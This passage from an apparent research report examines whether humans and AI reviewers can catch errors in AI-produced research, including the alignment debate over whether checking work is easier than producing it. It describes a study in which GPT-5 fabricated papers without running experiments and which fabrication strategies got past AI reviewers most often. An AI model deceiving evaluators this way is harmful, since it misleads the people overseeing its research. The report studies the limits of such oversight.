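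| What the reader examined | Best model | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to medical questions | 80% | 34% |
| Answers on US law, sentence by sentence | 82% | 59% |
| Answers on surgery, sentence by sentence | 82% | 85% |
| Arguments about whether a program works | 77% | 60% |
| Arguments that reach the right verdict on a program for a wrong reason | 40% | 26% |

The first row comes closest to answering this section's question. Its errors were mistakes that models made on difficult questions, rather than errors planted by researchers. A single clinician could name only about a third of them, similar to the share that the BMJ's reviewers caught. A panel of clinicians might have done better, as the three who voted on surgery did. The best model did much better than the single clinician, but it was one of the 2025 models that Recchia and colleagues tested, and newer models have since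 replaced it.

The last row is more worrying for conceptual arguments. Suppose a program fails, and the argument that it fails rests on a line that is actually harmless. A reader who agrees that the program fails has little reason to look closely at the explanation. Both people and models often missed such errors. Someone who already accepts the successor theory's conclusion may likewise not check its argument closely.

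But the marking may explain part of the low score. Readers got credit only for describing the same error as the expert whose notes served as the answer key, and a language model was used to compare the descriptions. Skilled programmers agreed with each other so little on these items that some items may have had more than one defensible answer.

### Papers about experiments that never happened

In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could get worthless research past AI reviewers. They had GPT-5 write machine learning papers without running any experiments. It invented the data, drew the graphs and used one or more of five strategies, such as claiming extraordinary gains or hiding a gap in a proof. Three OpenAI models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) then reviewed the papers.

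To decide what counted as acceptance, the researchers ran the same reviewers on 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025, a leading conference. They set one threshold to match the conference's acceptance rate of about 32 per cent, and a slightly lower one at which people were at least as likely to accept a paper as to reject it.

| Strategy | Accepted, stricter threshold | Accepted, lower threshold | At least one reviewer raised an integrity concern |
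|---|---|---|---|
| Extraordinary gains | 67.0% | 82.0% | 39.5% |
| Elaborate statistics | 53.5% | 69.7% | 31.8% |
| Polished presentation | 44.0% | 59.0% | 30.6% |
| Hidden gap in a proof | 35.4% | 53.5% | 34.1% |
| Favourable comparisons only | 32.0% | 49.0% | 35.2% |
| All five | 52.0% | 69.0% | 51.7% |

At the stricter threshold, papers reporting invented gains did about twice as well as real submissions. The reviewers rewarded impressive results, and a reader can't tell from the paper alone whether anyone obtained them.

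When o3 raised an integrity concern about a paper, it still gave the paper a score high enough for acceptance in 26 to 52 per cent of cases, depending on the strategy. Jiang and colleagues then prompted the reviewer models to look for fabrication. The share of papers on which at least one model raised a concern rose from 57.3 to 86.0 per cent, but the acceptance rate also rose, from 28 to 44 per cent. An evaluator who asks models to review a theory should therefore read their objections rather than rely on their overall scores.

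The models also could not reliably separate fabricated papers from real ones. When tested on 50 of each, o3 was right 67 per cent of the time at best, and it wrongly flagged 45 per cent of the real papers. The other two models were right at most 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

All three reviewers were AI models that are now old, and no people reviewed these papers. The comparison with conceptual work is also imperfect. A careful author can fabricate an experiment without leaving any trace in the text, whereas a reader can examine every step of a philosophical argument. The papers with a gap in a proof are the nearest equivalent, and the reviewers accepted them about as often as the conference accepts real papers.

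### Errors that the original authors admitted

Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using 91 real errors from 83 scientific papers. The papers' authors had acknowledged each error, and each had led to a correction or a retraction. The best model, o3, found 21.1 per cent of these errors, and only 6.1 per cent of the problems it reported were among them.

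The second figure may be too harsh. Son and colleagues counted every report outside their list as false, because their case studies suggested that the papers contained few other real errors. *To Err Is Human* (2025) had people check a model's reports. They confirmed 263 of the 316 mistakes (83.2 per cent) that it reported in 60 published AI papers, or more than four per paper. The same model found only 60 per cent of 90 planted mistakes.

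Those checks also show that finding a mistake doesn't settle how much it matters. The people classed 86 of the 263 confirmed mistakes as substantive and the model classed 76, but only 62 were in both groups. On a conceptual question, most of the disagreement would be about how much a mistake matters, since nearly every long argument has a loose step and its author will say it is harmless.

Newer systems are much better at finding errors in proofs. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on 29 of the errors that Son and colleagues had collected, all in the equations or proofs of mathematics and computer science papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 in a single attempt. The Paper Assistant Tool, which divides a paper into parts, spends more computing time on the difficult ones and combines the findings, found 26.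 In one paper on Banach spaces, Gemini accepted a false claim in its single attempt, while the tool built a counterexample that invalidated the main theorem.

These results aren't comparable with o3's 21.1 per cent, because the new test covers fewer kinds of error and is graded more leniently. The retractions had also been public for some time, so some may have been in Gemini's training data. The test also didn't count false alarms.

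Google offered the tool to people submitting papers to two conferences and surveyed them about it. At STOC, a theory conference, 11.6 per cent of respondents said it had found a theoretical error that took more than an hour to fix. At ICML, a machine learning conference, 35.4 per cent said the same. One author described "an embarrassingly simple bug that evaded us for months". Authors know their own papers better than anyone else does, so these replies are good evidence that expertise alone doesn't expose even simple faults. They may exaggerate how common such faults are, because the surveys drew fewer than one response for every five submissions (own arithmetic) and authors with a dramatic story had more reason to reply.

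The tool also made mistakes. Only 55.8 per cent of the STOC respondents and 64.8 per cent of the ICML respondents said that its feedback was mostly or entirely factual. Its developers report that one of the most frequent complaints was that it called correct proofs wrong.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports the same trade-off. In that study, 45 scientists judged reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. The models raised significant points more often than even the best human reviewer of each paper, but a smaller share of what they wrote was correct. The scientists rated GPT-5.2's review at least as highly as the best human one on 48.6 per cent of papers. An extra objection helps an evaluator only if she can tell whether it is right, and a model's objections to the successor theory would be harder to check than its objections to a proof.

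### What every reader missed

Two recent studies planted errors in papers and gave them to many AI systems. In one, *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026), the best systems found 70.6 per cent of the errors in astrophysics papers and 81.1 per cent in machine learning papers. Most systems had a false alarm rate below 10 per cent. Three leading models given the same prompt differed by about 50 percentage points, so readers learn very little from being told that an AI reviewed a paper unless they know which AI it was.

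Wrong citations were the hardest errors to find in astrophysics. Some reversed the conclusion of the cited paper, which a reader can't detect without knowing that paper. The one system that had to fetch and read the cited papers found 46.7 per cent of these errors, and no other system found more than 26.7 per cent. In machine learning, where the models seem to know the literature better, fetching the papers gave no advantage. If the successor theory relies on a little-read theorem or an obscure philosophy paper, the evaluator should give the reviewer the source.

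Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best of 11 AI systems found 71 and the worst found 30. All 11 together found 93. The best system made 512 comments, about 51 per paper, and nobody checked how many of the comments that didn't match a planted error were right.

All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one case, Litvak had deleted the statements about what the researchers had measured and whether they had registered their plans beforehand. Without these, a reader can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and reported the one that worked, so a careful reviewer would have asked about them.

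Seven of the 100 errors escaped all 11 systems, far more than chance would predict. If the systems had made independent mistakes and all the errors had been equally hard to find, there would have been only about a 1.5 per cent chance of even one error escaping them all (own arithmetic). The systems seem much more likely to share a blind spot, and we know roughly what it is.

The most damaging fault in a conceptual argument is often an omission, either an objection the author never mentions or a kind of case the theory doesn't consider. Herreshoff's sequence of systems failed this way, and only the button example exposed it. An evaluator can't expect reviewers to notice such omissions unprompted, but she could ask each of them, before they read the theory, to list what any theory of justified trust must address, and then compare the lists with the text.

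Results from tests with planted errors depend on who plants the errors. For *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), people checked 40 errors that an automated process had inserted. They judged that 33 were real errors and two were not, and couldn't decide on the other five. Litvak checked only some of his planted errors, and he admits that nobody knows how common each kind of error is in ordinary papers. A system that finds 71 of his errors might therefore find many more or many fewer naturally occurring ones.

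All of these studies also leave out the disputes that concern this report. Zubeldia and colleagues planted only errors that a reader can locate and verify. Son and colleagues accepted an error only if the paper's authors had conceded it, because much of the work was in unsettled areas. That requirement would exclude most disputes over philosophical premises, since philosophers rarely publish a retraction when a premise is attacked.

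### When the readers had done the same research

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) comes closer to the evaluator's situation. The researchers gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The people who wrote the submissions then graded the results.

The agents did all of the engineering without human help, but they made no substantial progress towards answering the questions.

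An outsider could have seen that the code ran and the experiments were complete, but she would have needed a clear idea of what counts as an answer to see that the experiments left the main question open. The graders had a clear idea because they had already worked on the question themselves. An ordinary reviewer might have been more impressed, as the model reviewers were by papers that had no experiments.

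Two cases can't show how often this happens, and people may judge a rival answer to their own question harshly. The method is also hard to use on the successor theory because it requires someone who has already made good progress on the problem, and in that case the evaluator would need the AI's theory less.

### Is checking easier than producing?

Proposals to have AI systems do conceptual safety research usually assume that people can check such work more easily than they could produce it. Jan Leike, then leading alignment research at OpenAI, defended this assumption as a general principle in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). He argued that solutions to many formal problems are much faster to check than to find, and that shoppers can compare phones they could never build. He granted that reviews of academic papers are noisy, but pointed out that reviewing a paper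 takes hours while the research takes months.

Paul Christiano, who co-invented debate, made a similar case in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He argued from practical experience of research and development, where he thinks checking work is far easier than producing it in almost every field.

The planted-error studies suggest that reviewing research takes much less effort than doing it, as Leike says, but that effort is the wrong thing to compare. In a few hours, a reviewer finds only about 30 per cent of the major errors. Someone who must avoid accepting flawed research needs a far more thorough check, which could take as much work as the original research.

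Leike can fairly reply that he always wanted AI systems to help people with the checking. Together, the general-purpose models that Litvak tested found 91 of 100 errors, and none cost more than eight cents per error it found. This supports his view in fields where researchers agree on what an error is. The support doesn't yet extend to conceptual questions, where a person would have to judge most of the objections herself.

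John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, disputed the principle that checking is generally easier than generating in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022). He thinks people get it from the problems in NP, the class that also appears in the theory of debate. But NP contains, by definition, problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it can't show that checking is easy elsewhere. His counterexample is the task of writing a computer program that eventually stops. This is easy, since the program can just print one word and end, but no procedure can determine for every program whether it will stop.

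One can answer that the evaluator may reject any program whose author doesn't supply a proof that it stops. The rules of debate similarly exclude arguments that are too sensitive to single claims. This approach will sometimes reject good work. It also requires agreement on what a proof would look like, which exists for programs but not for justified trust.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI is more pessimistic. In *AGI Ruin* (2022) he argued that people would be unable to check any output of a very powerful AI that was important enough to make the world safe. He also claimed that most people entering alignment research can't tell good work from bad, and the funders can't either. Christiano thought the first claim was probably wrong and clearly overconfident.

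The experiments in this section don't test Yudkowsky's first claim, because their systems were not that powerful. The evidence on his second claim, about present-day readers, is mixed. The specialists who rated short critiques for Cooper and colleagues agreed fairly well with each other, which would be surprising if nobody could recognise a good argument. The group that developed the theories of self-trust also found the fault in one of its own best ideas within about a year, but its members were among the few people in the world who had worked on the problem.

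That fits Wentworth's argument in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) that people who commission research they don't understand will be limited by their own understanding, however capable the researcher is. The study of the two unpublished papers doesn't test this, because its graders had done the same research themselves. To test it, someone would have to give the agents' results to outsiders as well and see whether they reached the same verdict as the graders.

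Joe Carlsmith takes a middle position in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He divides research into work that aims to raise a number, ordinary experimental science, and conceptual research, which he thinks is the hardest to evaluate. He still sees a real chance of automating alignment research safely, partly because AI systems could first do a lot of experimental work whose results would help people with the rest. But, as Bowkis and colleagues pointed out, someone still has to judge what the experiments imply.

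Nearly all the figures in this section come from Carlsmith's first two kinds of research. Experts who miss two thirds of the errors in a medical paper might miss even more in a theory of trust, but this isn't certain. The medical reviewers were probably reading quickly, and some faults in an argument are easier to see than a fault in a trial.

An evaluator could test her specialists before relying on their approval by planting errors in published papers on decision theory or self-trust. She could reverse an inference in one paper, change the meaning of a term halfway through another, and delete the reply to a standard objection from a third. If the specialists who found no error in the successor theory also missed most of these, their approval would give her little reassurance. Even if they found them all, they could still miss kinds of error that no one would know how to plant.
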